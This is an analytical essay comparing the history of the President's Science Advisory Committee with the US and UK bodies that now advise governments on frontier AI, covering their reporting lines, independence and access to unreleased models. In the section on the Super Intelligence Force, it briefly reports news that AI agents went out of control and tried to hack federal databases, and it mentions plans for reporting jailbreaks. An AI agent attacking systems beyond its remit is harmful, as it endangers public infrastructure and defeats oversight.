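# What the history of the President's Science Advisory Committee implies for expert advice to governments on frontier AI

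## PSAC and the bodies that now advise governments on AI

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) was a part-time committee of outside scientists and engineers that sat in the White House from 1957 until early 1973, when President Richard Nixon abolished it. It advised US presidents Dwight Eisenhower, John Kennedy, Lyndon Johnson and Nixon on science and technology, and much of its work was military. It was unusually influential in its early years.

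Governments have to make decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta know far more about these models than any ministry does, and several official bodies exist to narrow that gap. PSAC is an obvious comparison for these bodies because it did a similar job for missiles and satellites. How much governments can learn from the comparison depends on how PSAC worked and on what does its work today.

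### How PSAC worked

PSAC began as the Science Advisory Committee, which President Harry Truman set up on 20 April 1951 inside the Office of Defense Mobilization, an agency that prepared the economy for war. The committee's purpose was to advise the president on science in general and defence in particular, according to *United States. Science Advisory Committee*, an entry in the American Institute of Physics' online Physics History Network. In October and November 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellites, Sputnik 1 and Sputnik 2. On 21 November Eisenhower expanded the committee, moved it into the White House and renamed it the President's Science Advisory Committee.

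PSAC kept most of the old committee's members. Eleven people, including the physicists Hans Bethe and I. I. Rabi, were serving on the old committee in 1957, and the Physics History Network's companion entry, *United States. President's Science Advisory Committee*, lists nine of them as founding members of PSAC. The committee's place in government and its leadership did change. Eisenhower created the post of science adviser, a full-time presidential aide who also chaired PSAC.

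The appendix *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, which dates from shortly after PSAC ended, describes the mature committee as eighteen scientists and engineers who served four-year terms and met in Washington for two days each month. The terms were staggered, so four or five seats opened in a typical year and a new president inherited much of his predecessor's committee. The Physics History Network lists ten members who joined before Nixon took office in January 1969 and stayed until 1970 or later.

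PSAC's eighteen members each gave two days a month. That comes to about 430 working days a year, less than two full-time employees work. The committee could not have studied a missile defence in any depth in that time, so its members supervised specialist panels that did the studying. Together the panels drew in several hundred scientists and covered subjects including strategic weapons, military aircraft, and command, control and intelligence. The science adviser also had a full-time staff that included about a dozen scientists. From 1962 this staff was called the Office of Science and Technology (OST).

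In these years the Defense Department took advice from its Defense Science Board, whose 24 members came mainly from defence-related industries, and the Atomic Energy Commission from its own General Advisory Committee. PSAC, the science adviser and OST advised the president and the Budget Bureau, which reviewed the agencies' spending requests. An agency that wants a new weapon is a poor judge of whether it will work. *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations* says the principal function of PSAC, the adviser and OST was to check the "sometimes self-serving recommendations" that agencies sent to the White House.

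Six men served as science adviser. James Killian (1957–59) and George Kistiakowsky (1959–61) served Eisenhower, Jerome Wiesner (1961–63) served Kennedy, Donald Hornig (1964–69) served Johnson, and Lee DuBridge (1969–70) and Edward David (1970–73) served Nixon. The Physics History Network instead has Wiesner leaving in 1964 and David starting in 1971. All but David had sat on PSAC or its predecessor before taking the job, and DuBridge had chaired the predecessor from 1952 to 1956. So for most of its life, PSAC had chairmen who already knew how the committee worked when they were appointed.

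### Committees of outsiders

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is the current body that most resembles PSAC on paper. Congress called for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) cites section 5104 of that act as its authority. That section directs the secretary of commerce to establish the committee in consultation with the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the secretaries of defence, energy and state, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence.

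NAIAC's job is to advise the president and the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates the federal AI research effort. The committee's official web page, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, is published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that provides its management support. The page lists about thirteen topics that the statute assigns to the committee, including US competitiveness in AI, the state of the science, the AI workforce, accountability and legal rights, international cooperation, and opportunities for different regions of the country. Close to half concern the running of the federal initiative itself, including its progress, its funding balance, its management, and whether it needs updating. The list does not include whether a particular model is dangerous, which is the closest AI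 equivalent to the questions that PSAC's weapons panels worked on.

According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §9414*, the statute also required NAIAC to report to the president and certain congressional committees within a year of January 2021, and requires another report at least every three years. The committee operates under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which sets rules on openness, balance and renewal for US advisory committees, but its own statute exempts it from section 14 of FACA, which ends a committee after two years unless it is renewed.

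According to the text at FindLaw, the law requires the secretary of commerce to appoint members from academic institutions, companies in diverse sectors, non-profit and civil society groups (including civil rights and disability rights organisations) and federal laboratories, and to consider geography. The secretary must also seek recommendations from Congress, industry, non-profits and the scientific community, according to the version at govinfo. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists the first members, appointed in April 2022, and their employers. Twelve of the 27 worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Anthropic. Seven came from universities, and the other eight came from non-profits, a software trade association and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation.

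NAIAC's members were a cross-section of people with a stake in AI. That is a reasonable way to form a committee, but it differs from Eisenhower's PSAC, which consisted of scientists and engineers. NAIAC's members had to represent perspectives as well as expertise, and a committee built that way is better placed to say what various groups will accept than to check a technical claim.

It is also hard to tell how active NAIAC is. In July 2026 its page listed no scheduled meetings and no members, and readers had to write to NIST for the names. That doesn't prove the committee is dormant, but there was little public sign of activity from the body Congress designated to advise the president on AI, in a year when AI policy was moving very fast.

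The other committee of outsiders is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), PSAC's present-day successor. It covers all of science and technology, so AI is one subject among many. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017), a history of presidential science advice, describes PCAST as a council of external advisers established by executive order, with the president's assistant for science and technology as a co-chair. PCAST closely resembles PSAC, which also consisted of outsiders, had a White House aide in the chair, and had no basis in statute. The assistant usually also directs OSTP, which Congress created in 1976 after OST was abolished, so the science adviser's job survives too, in a somewhat different form.

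### Institutes that test models

PSAC had no equivalent of the government institutes that now evaluate AI systems. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025, as MeriTalk reported, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It took its current name in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", an order that Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes at length. Its tasks have changed little, and the list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the one from June 2025 almost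 word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

According to that list, CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and develops evaluation methods with the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and others. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements with CAISI in 2026. These allow for pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it, and for assessments after release.

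CAISI has other duties that could conflict with its testing role. It is industry's main point of contact in the federal government, and it represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. It therefore evaluates the products of companies whose interests it is also supposed to advance abroad, and it needs their consent to do the evaluations. PSAC existed to scrutinise agencies that were promoting their own programmes. CAISI's results may still be sound, but its position is closer to that of those agencies than to PSAC's.

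The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also tests frontier models. The UK government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, the British and American institutes conducted a joint pre-deployment test while both still had "Safety" in their names.

### A task force of officials

The newest body, the Super Intelligence Force, differs from the others. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, days after meeting the heads of the largest US AI companies, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who is a lawyer and former financial regulator. The White House released few details at the time, and most public information comes from press accounts of a charter.

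Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs from that charter: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and the director of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Serving officials run the Force, but it also includes two outsiders: Condoleezza Rice, who was secretary of state under George W. Bush, and David Sacks, who used to be Trump's AI czar.

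The Force has 120 days to write a report for the president and his chief of staff. The subjects include AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of too much regulation. One question in its charter is whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their systems' safeguards. The Force is not a research laboratory, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* points out, so it will have to get its technical evidence elsewhere.

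### One committee's work in several hands

| Body | Founding instrument | Reports to | Who sits on it | Access to secrets | Tests anything itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSAC (1957–73) | Presidential decision, no statute | The president, with advice also to the Budget Bureau | Eighteen outside scientists and engineers; science adviser as chair | Yes, including weapons and intelligence | No; panels analysed and advised |
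| NAIAC | Statute of 2020 | The president and the National AI Initiative Office; periodic reports to Congress | Outsiders from companies, universities and civil society; 27 at the start | None in its published mandate | No |
| PCAST | Executive order | The president | Outside advisers; White House science aide as co-chair | Possible for members with clearances | No |
| CAISSI | Executive order of 2023, since reorganised by the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, through NIST | Government staff | Unreleased models, by agreement with developers; its own evaluations are unclassified | Yes |
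| UK AISI | Government decision, no statute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Government staff | Unreleased models, by agreement with developers | Yes |
| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement and charter, October 2026 | The president and his chief of staff | Senior officials, with two outside participants | Yes, through members' own offices | No |

No other body in the table matches PSAC, which combined people from outside government, access to secret information, enough technical labour to work through a problem, and a full-time aide who could take the result to the president. PCAST has the outsiders and the aide. The testing institutes have the technical labour and see models before the public does, but they are government units inside ordinary departments. The Force has access to secret information and the president's attention, but its chair has no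 background in AI research.

More than one federal agency has a role in reviewing unreleased AI models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for the government to examine the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency leads the selection of models for this process, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). CAISI also has a role in the administration's testing framework.

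This division causes practical problems, and the administration seems to have noticed them. In October 2026 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISSI's leadership closer to where AI decisions are made. If the report is right, the White House is trying to bring testing closer to decision-making, as PSAC's position did for analysis, although the people moving are officials, unlike PSAC's members.

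Some of the split reflects the nature of the work, so the table is not simply a list of defects. A body that tests models needs laboratories, computing power and permanent staff, and nobody could run it on two days a month. It is therefore more useful to take one feature of PSAC at a time and compare it with the present bodies that have or lack that feature.

### When a lesson carries over

A feature of PSAC carries over to advice on AI if it caused PSAC's influence or failure, and if whatever made the feature work also exists for AI or is something a government could build.

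Even if PSAC's monthly two-day meetings of outside experts helped Eisenhower, that schedule fails the second condition. Under the June 2026 order, the government has at most 30 days with a new model. A committee on PSAC's schedule would probably meet once in that time, quite possibly before the testers had any results. The panels and full-time staff might satisfy the condition, because they could work between meetings.

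The causal condition is harder to meet. PSAC's basic design (eighteen seats, four-year terms, a science adviser in the chair) stayed much the same under presidents who treated it very differently. The design may have been necessary for PSAC's influence, but it can't by itself explain why that influence rose or fell. According to the Congressional Research Service, the role and influence of White House science bodies have depended on the president, the science adviser and the rapport between them. These factors may explain the changes in PSAC's influence, though a charter can't create rapport.

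The move of 1957 doesn't show whether access creates influence, because Sputnik happened at the same moment. Nine of eleven members carried over from a defence agency to the White House, so the committee's new position is a natural explanation for any rise in its standing afterwards. But Eisenhower moved the committee because he had suddenly come to want scientific advice, and a president who wants advice will probably listen to it wherever the advisers work. His demand for advice could therefore explain both the committee's access and its influence. If access is the cause, a government can improve its advice on AI by moving an office, but if demand is the cause, the move achieves little until the president wants advice.

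One committee, over sixteen years in one country, can't settle questions of this sort. PSAC's features arrived together and mostly disappeared together, so it is hard to say what each contributed. Much of the testimony also comes from insiders, who are less impartial than outsiders about whether presidents were wise to consult them. The Physics History Network lists about thirty oral-history interviews with members and associates of the committee.

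Evidence beyond PSAC supports the lesson that a president can easily get rid of an advisory body with no statute behind it. The Congressional Research Service describes presidents from the 1930s onwards disbanding such bodies, then forming new ones when they needed advice again. It also quotes an Energy Department budget document that recorded PCAST as dissolved in 2017. Claims about access to secrets or the calibre of members deserve less confidence because they rely much more heavily on PSAC's own record.

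## Access to the president or prime minister

PSAC reported to the president through the science adviser, so a panel's conclusions could reach the president without first passing through the department whose programme they criticised. Such a reporting line does not guarantee influence. In *Fly Me to the Moon*, a Leiden University thesis on PSAC and space policy, Rouwmaat (2020) argues that the committee's influence depended on the political relevance of its advice, the science adviser's political tact, and the president's willingness to take advice.

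### How trust worked under Eisenhower

Eisenhower already trusted some of these scientists before Sputnik. He knew Rabi from Columbia University, which Eisenhower had run before entering politics. Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had led a secret study for him in 1954 and 1955 on how to guard the United States against surprise attack. Members of that study persuaded Eisenhower to build the U-2 spy plane.

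After Sputnik, these acquaintances became the basis for a formal office. On 15 October 1957, eleven days after the first launch, Eisenhower met the old Science Advisory Committee, and Rabi, its chairman, urged him to appoint a full-time science adviser. Eisenhower announced Killian's appointment in a televised speech on 7 November. He had to show an alarmed country that he was acting and decide how much to spend. The same day, another panel told the National Security Council (NSC), where the president discusses defence and foreign policy with his senior officials, that the country needed to spend tens of billions of dollars more on missiles and fallout shelters. Wiesner had served on that panel, so scientists did not always argue for restraint.

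Killian could see the president directly, and he attended the NSC meetings where military services made their case for new weapons. The Budget Bureau could object to a weapon's cost but could not judge whether, for example, its radar would work. A PSAC panel could judge that, and the science adviser could bring its findings to the same meeting. Eisenhower then had a second technical opinion before he decided, from people outside the service that wanted the money.

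Eisenhower wanted a science adviser partly because he thought an unlimited arms race would damage the economy, and he spent much of his second term resisting requests for more weapons. As a retired five-star general, he could dispute the strategy behind a request but not the engineering. The Air Force, for example, wanted the B-70, a bomber designed to fly at three times the speed of sound. Eisenhower doubted that it would be much use once long-range missiles were ready. Kistiakowsky, his science adviser, agreed, and in late 1959 the president cut the programme back to a prototype. In *In Sputnik's Shadow* (2008), the historian Zuoyue Wang puts this kind of scepticism about what technology could do at the centre of PSAC's work. It is hard to say how much Kistiakowsky influenced the B-70 decision, since the two men agreed from the start, but he could give Eisenhower a technical case for it.

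Much of the evidence for the warmth between Eisenhower and his science advisers comes from the advisers. Killian wrote in his memoir, *Sputnik, Scientists, and Eisenhower* (1977), that Eisenhower, near the end of his life, told him the scientists were among the few people in Washington who seemed to be there to help the country and not themselves. Killian had an obvious interest in remembering that. Kistiakowsky's *A Scientist at the White House* (1976) is better evidence because it is a diary he kept in office. Eisenhower also sent Kistiakowsky to review the military's nuclear war plan in 1960, which suggests real trust.

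### What changed under Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon

Wiesner was at least as close to Kennedy as Killian had been to Eisenhower. He had advised Kennedy during the 1960 campaign and led his transition team on space. Yet Kennedy went against his scientists' advice on Apollo, the largest technical project of his presidency.

According to Rouwmaat, PSAC had consistently advised against sending people to the moon. Its members preferred satellites, which promised better weather forecasts, communications and measurements of the atmosphere, and they saw no scientific gain in sending a person when a robot could go. In December 1960 Wiesner wrote that he knew of no scientist who would support even the existing level of space exploration for its scientific goals alone. Kennedy considered the advice carefully, Rouwmaat writes, but he wanted the landing for American prestige. He announced the plan to Congress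 in May 1961, and it eventually cost $24.5 billion.

Kennedy also had more people to consult than Eisenhower had. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, hired economists and mathematicians to compare weapons by cost and effect. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, built a White House staff that handled many of the questions on which Eisenhower had consulted Killian. Since 1958 the Pentagon had also had a powerful director of research and engineering, who could judge the armed services' proposals from inside the department. Herbert York, a founding member of PSAC, was the first director.

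Johnson inherited his science adviser, Hornig, whom Kennedy had chosen shortly before his death. Johnson and Hornig were never close, and the Vietnam War set the White House against the universities that supplied many of PSAC's members. Johnson did sometimes give scientists his full attention. In January 1967 he called in Hornig, the three previous science advisers, and past and present Pentagon research directors, and asked whether the country should deploy a defence against ballistic missiles. They advised against it, but in September McNamara announced a limited version.

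Under Nixon, the national security adviser Henry Kissinger kept strategic weapons policy largely within his own staff. After Nixon abolished PSAC and OST in 1973, Guy Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, became science adviser. Stever's *In War and Peace* (2002) describes science being "tossed out of the White House". The president still had a science adviser in name, but Stever worked outside the White House and ran an agency with its own budget to defend. PSAC had existed partly to give the president advice from people who had no agency budget to defend.

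### Why PSAC lost its access

Personal rapport explains some of this. It fits the Eisenhower years and Johnson's distance from Hornig. It does not fit the moon decision, where Kennedy liked his adviser, heard him out and overruled him. It also fits poorly with the 1967 meeting on missile defence, where four science advisers spoke directly to the president and did not change the outcome. Rapport can get an adviser a hearing, but the president may still have other reasons to reject the advice.

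The growth of rival advisers reduced PSAC's access more steadily. In 1957 a president who doubted the Pentagon's engineering had few other people to consult, but ten years later he had several well-staffed offices. PSAC had helped to bring this about. York took its way of thinking to the Pentagon, and Spurgeon Keeny, an arms-control specialist, worked for the science adviser and for Bundy at the same time. Some of the access PSAC lost therefore passed to other technical advisers, and technical advice as a whole may have lost less access than the committee did. The growth of rivals explains why later presidents needed PSAC less, but not why it was abolished, because keeping a committee that merely duplicates other people's work is little trouble for a president.

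The remaining explanation is that PSAC's advice and the presidents' aims diverged. The moon landing comes close to a controlled comparison, because PSAC gave Eisenhower and Kennedy much the same advice and each president had a science adviser he trusted. Eisenhower wanted to save money and accepted the advice, but Kennedy wanted prestige and rejected it. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit in April 1961, which raised the political stakes. This explanation also accounts for the influence that Kennedy's scientists kept on other subjects. For example, Kennedy, Wiesner and many of Wiesner's colleagues all wanted a treaty to limit nuclear tests, and Kennedy secured one in 1963.

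In *Science at the White House*, the physician and scientist Edward Burger (1980) gives a similar explanation for the end of the science office. He argues that the office tried to do its job too well and became a political liability, and he rejects the popular view that Nixon's people simply disliked scientists and academics. The dislike was real, though. In August 1974, two weeks after Nixon resigned, the White House aide Clay Whitehead sent a colleague a list of scientists who might meet President Ford. He insisted that the group include people from outside the "academic physicist-dominated science establishment" (Whitehead 1974). One memo can't show what a whole staff thought, but it suggests that some aides had come to see the scientists as a faction. Years of unwelcome advice could have produced that view. If so, the hostility resulted from the divergence and is not a competing explanation.

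People who had worked inside the system were pessimistic about how long it could have lasted. *Presidential Science Advice* (Simmons, 1975), a memo to Ford's aide Jim Cannon, quotes an unnamed insider who compared the creation of the White House science apparatus to a heart transplant that met "a hell of a need". David Beckler, PSAC's executive officer, titled his 1974 account in *Daedalus* "The Precarious Life of Science in the White House". *Mr. President, What About...?* (Mervis) describes a later symposium of past and present science advisers in Boston, where the panel could not agree on any of the structures that speakers proposed for advising the president.

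Divergence between what the president wanted and what the committee recommended therefore explains the most, followed by competition from rival advisers. Both are reasons to think that a direct reporting line matters less than an organisation chart suggests. Direct access let PSAC's advice reach the president in time and undiluted, which mattered a great deal under Eisenhower, but it couldn't make a president want what the committee recommended.

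### The lines that exist now

NAIAC reports to the president through the Commerce Department, and nobody in the White House has the job of raising its reports with him when a relevant decision comes up. Raising PSAC's reports with Eisenhower at such times was a large part of Killian's job.

Britain began with a body much closer to PSAC. In spring 2023, Rishi Sunak's government set up a taskforce on advanced AI, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth and reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it became what is now UK AISI. UK AISI formally reports through its department, which puts it somewhat further from the prime minister. But this more ordinary place in government may have helped it outlast Sunak, who lost office in July 2024.

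UK AISI has since gained a personal link to the prime minister alongside its departmental one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, reports that Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. This is the present arrangement most like PSAC's, because one person both knows the technical work and has a reason to meet the prime minister. Transformer judges that UK AISI has more influence across its government than CAISI does, and points to its work with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. It is unclear how much of that influence comes from Leung's second job, since UK AISI is also far larger than CAISI and good work would win it some influence whoever represented it. The personal link has the same weakness as PSAC's, because a new prime minister can choose a different adviser.

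In Washington, the Super Intelligence Force has the shortest formal reporting line to the president. Trump said that Clayton and the three vice chairs would report to him and to Susie Wiles, then his chief of staff. Emil Michael, the vice chair from the Pentagon, holds a post descended from the one York took in 1958. York's office competed with PSAC for the president's attention, and its successor now helps run the Force. Like PSAC, the Force grew out of public alarm. CNN (2026) reports that it was created after several incidents in which AI agents went out of control, including attempts to hack into federal databases.

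The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October 2026 and adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That started its 120-day clock, which runs out on 12 February 2027. The leaders divided up the work (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a group on the voluntary safety accord that AI companies had signed in September. Michael is to build a system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The Force asked PCAST to write a technical assessment of the risks. It also wants a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, but it discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission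 Report On Technology's Risks*.

On 3 December members of the Force met six of the companies to set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January. These officials were carrying out a policy, whereas the job of PSAC's panels was to tell the president whether a policy rested on sound technical claims.

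The chief of staff through whom the Force reaches the president has already changed once. Stephen Miller replaced Wiles on 9 November, according to CBS News' *Trump installs Stephen Miller as White House chief of staff* (2026), less than four weeks after the Force adopted its charter. Miller is one of Trump's closest aides and the architect of his immigration policy. The Force still reports to the same two offices, but its leaders now have to re-establish with Miller whatever understanding they had with Wiles. PSAC's advisers faced a similar change only when a new president took office or one of the advisers left.

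The president's aims probably matter more than who his chief of staff is. CNN reports that Trump puts outpacing China and protecting the economic gains from AI ahead of public concerns about the technology, and that he has called some of those fears a "hoax". Eisenhower wanted reasons to refuse expensive weapons, and sceptical scientists could supply those reasons. Technical evidence that a model is dangerous does not help Trump in this way, because it supports the restrictions he has resisted. The Force may well keep its access anyway. Its leaders are his own appointees and have little reason to press a conclusion he dislikes, so their good access would be little indication of whether he hears unwelcome evidence.

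### Moving CAISSI's officials towards the White House

CAISSI has plenty of technical evidence but poor access to the president. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. CAISSI appears to have tested one of them days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the evaluations seemed to have little influence on the decision. It describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people the president listened to, including Sacks, Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. PSAC's members also had rivals for the president's attention, though these were mostly other analysts.

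The White House had been moving closer to CAISSI for some months before October. In about April, according to the report by The Information that CNA relayed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, OSTP director Michael Kratsios and Cairncross, to help manage it. Under the October plan, the CAISSI officials who moved would report to them. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* gave a slightly different account on 8 November. Two former officials told AP anonymously that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions. It is therefore uncertain whether anyone has changed jobs or whether staff at Commerce simply have new people to brief.

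AP reports that supporters of the move expect it to bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISSI needs both. Its director resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. Its budget was $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. UK AISI has about eight times as much by AP's figures and almost six times as much by Transformer's. Kratsios had already told a House hearing in July 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would give it $20 million a year, thought it needed closer to $100 million.

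PSAC's record gives this hope partial support. A place in the White House did help scientists whose president wanted their analysis. But Killian saw Eisenhower himself, while CAISSI's officials would answer to aides, who would decide what to pass on. Even a president's science adviser can be left out of a decision. George Keyworth, Ronald Reagan's science adviser, learned of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defence programme, only days before Reagan announced it in March 1983. Gregg Herken's *Cardinal Choices* (1992) covers the history of presidential science advice up to that programme. PSAC offers little guidance on money, because a part-time committee had no laboratories to pay for. Congress sets CAISSI's budget, and Kratsios was able to speak up for a larger one while CAISSI still answered to Commerce.

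Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. The two officials' records give them some grounds. In July 2025 Kratsios said the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for evaluating model safety, and he wanted it to return to standards and measurement, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. His later support for more money suggests that he now looks more favourably on testing, at least under the present administration. Cairncross was among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Khosla, Fisher and Randolph (2025), in *OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI*, make a related complaint about Kratsios's own office. They object that Congress created it to give the president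 objective advice, yet it asked the public which regulations were holding AI back, as if it had already settled on deregulation.

PSAC sat in the White House and still told presidents things they didn't want to hear, but its candour is a poor guide to how freely CAISSI's staff would speak under presidential supervision. PSAC's members were part-timers with careers elsewhere, so a professor who angered the president risked losing only a part-time appointment. CAISSI's evaluators are government employees, and in April the White House forced out their newly chosen director, Collin Burns, after four days.

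Keeping CAISSI in the Commerce Department wouldn't make it independent either. Burns lost his job while it was there, and NIST's history includes an older case. Early in Eisenhower's presidency, the Bureau of Standards, the Commerce agency that later became NIST, tested a battery additive called AD-X2 and found that it was worthless and would harm batteries over time. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science, Politics, and U.S. Democracy* reports that Senate Republicans accused the bureau of ignoring the "play of the marketplace". The administration dismissed the bureau's director, Allen Astin, but reinstated him after a public row, and the official who had urged his removal lost his own post. Eisenhower listened readily to PSAC on missiles, but his trust in Killian and Kistiakowsky did not automatically extend to every technical office beneath him, and his administration punished government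 scientists for a test result that hurt a business.

The worry about independence is better founded than the hope of influence, at least while the president shows little interest in evidence that would justify restrictions. CAISSI's new supervisors may not stay long enough to show which is right. Later in November the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer and a former corporate cybersecurity executive. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* cites a person familiar with the change as saying that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, and that replacing him was one of Miller's first tasks. Davies may be better able to understand what CAISSI's evaluators tell her, but they will have to earn her trust from the start.

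## Access to secret information and unreleased AI models

PSAC's advice on weapons depended on secret information about how the weapons worked and how the armed services planned to use them. Its chairmen could get that information because they worked for the president, who commanded the people who held it. The clearest example is Kistiakowsky's review of the first complete US plan for nuclear war in November 1960.

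The Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62, combined the nuclear forces of the Air Force, Navy and Army in one attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. A planning staff at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska wrote it in about four months under General Thomas Power, who also ran the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range bomber and missile force. Much of the public record of the review comes from the National Security Archive, a research group that gets government papers declassified. According to one of its collections, *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004), a full attack would have used 3,240 weapons against 1,060 targets. The military created a new security category, Extremely Sensitive Information, to limit who could read the plan.

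### How three visitors got to see the war plan

Eisenhower ordered the review, but the Navy seems to have prompted it. George Rathjens covered strategic weapons on Kistiakowsky's staff. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens* (1986), he said he understood that Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, feared the Air Force would use the plan to strengthen its position against the Navy, and that Burke lobbied Kistiakowsky and the president's naval aide for an inspection. Rathjens admitted that after 26 years he had trouble separating what he had known at the time from what he had read since.

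Eisenhower was also worried. In 1958 he heard a briefing on an attack that would put a weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, and he asked for something short of "100 per cent pulverization". Yet in February 1960 he approved the study that the planners in Omaha based their targeting on.

Kistiakowsky went to Omaha with a letter from the president that gave him, in a phrase Burr quotes, "about as much authority as that of the secretary of defense". Power's staff cooperated only because of the letter. Rathjens first went alone for a couple of days, then returned with Kistiakowsky and Herbert Scoville, who ran the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence. The planners briefed the three of them from 3 to 5 November. Kistiakowsky chaired PSAC, but his companions were government employees, so this was not a typical PSAC panel. The visit shows the most access that anyone in PSAC's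 part of the White House could get.

The planners explained that they chose targets, grouped neighbouring ones around a single aiming point, scored them for military worth and assigned weapons to them, using computers for some of the calculations. Strategic Air Command had won the job of writing the plan partly because it said it had the computers to do it.

Kistiakowsky wrote in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that the computers mattered much less than the briefers claimed. So many steps rested on judgement that the scoring system and the calculations built on it were "of very secondary importance". For two important parts of the plan, the staff ran the calculations and then redid the work by judgement. The Navy had concluded in October that SAC used computers for less than 5 per cent of the targeting work.

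### Overkill and the damage criteria

The main criticism concerned the damage criteria, which set how certain the planners had to be of destroying each target. Rathjens recalled that the Pentagon asked for about 90 per cent, and that the planners in Omaha treated this as a minimum and aimed for 97 per cent on many targets. Going from 90 to 97 per cent takes many more weapons.

If each weapon has a 60 per cent chance of destroying its target, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* weapons succeeds is 1 − 0.4ⁿ. That is 84 per cent for two weapons, 94 per cent for three and 97 per cent for four, so raising the goal from 90 to 97 per cent adds a fourth weapon to every target. More generally, the number of weapons needed is proportional to the logarithm of one divided by the failure rate that the planners will tolerate. This fits what York, the Pentagon's research director,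 told McNamara in February 1961, that lowering the goal from 90 to 70 per cent would halve the force required and raising it to 99 per cent would double it.

The Air Force could therefore turn a technical-looking percentage into an argument for more bombers and missiles. Kistiakowsky warned Eisenhower that when the planners wrote plans for the smaller force left after a surprise attack, poor methods could produce "evidence" that the United States had too few weapons.

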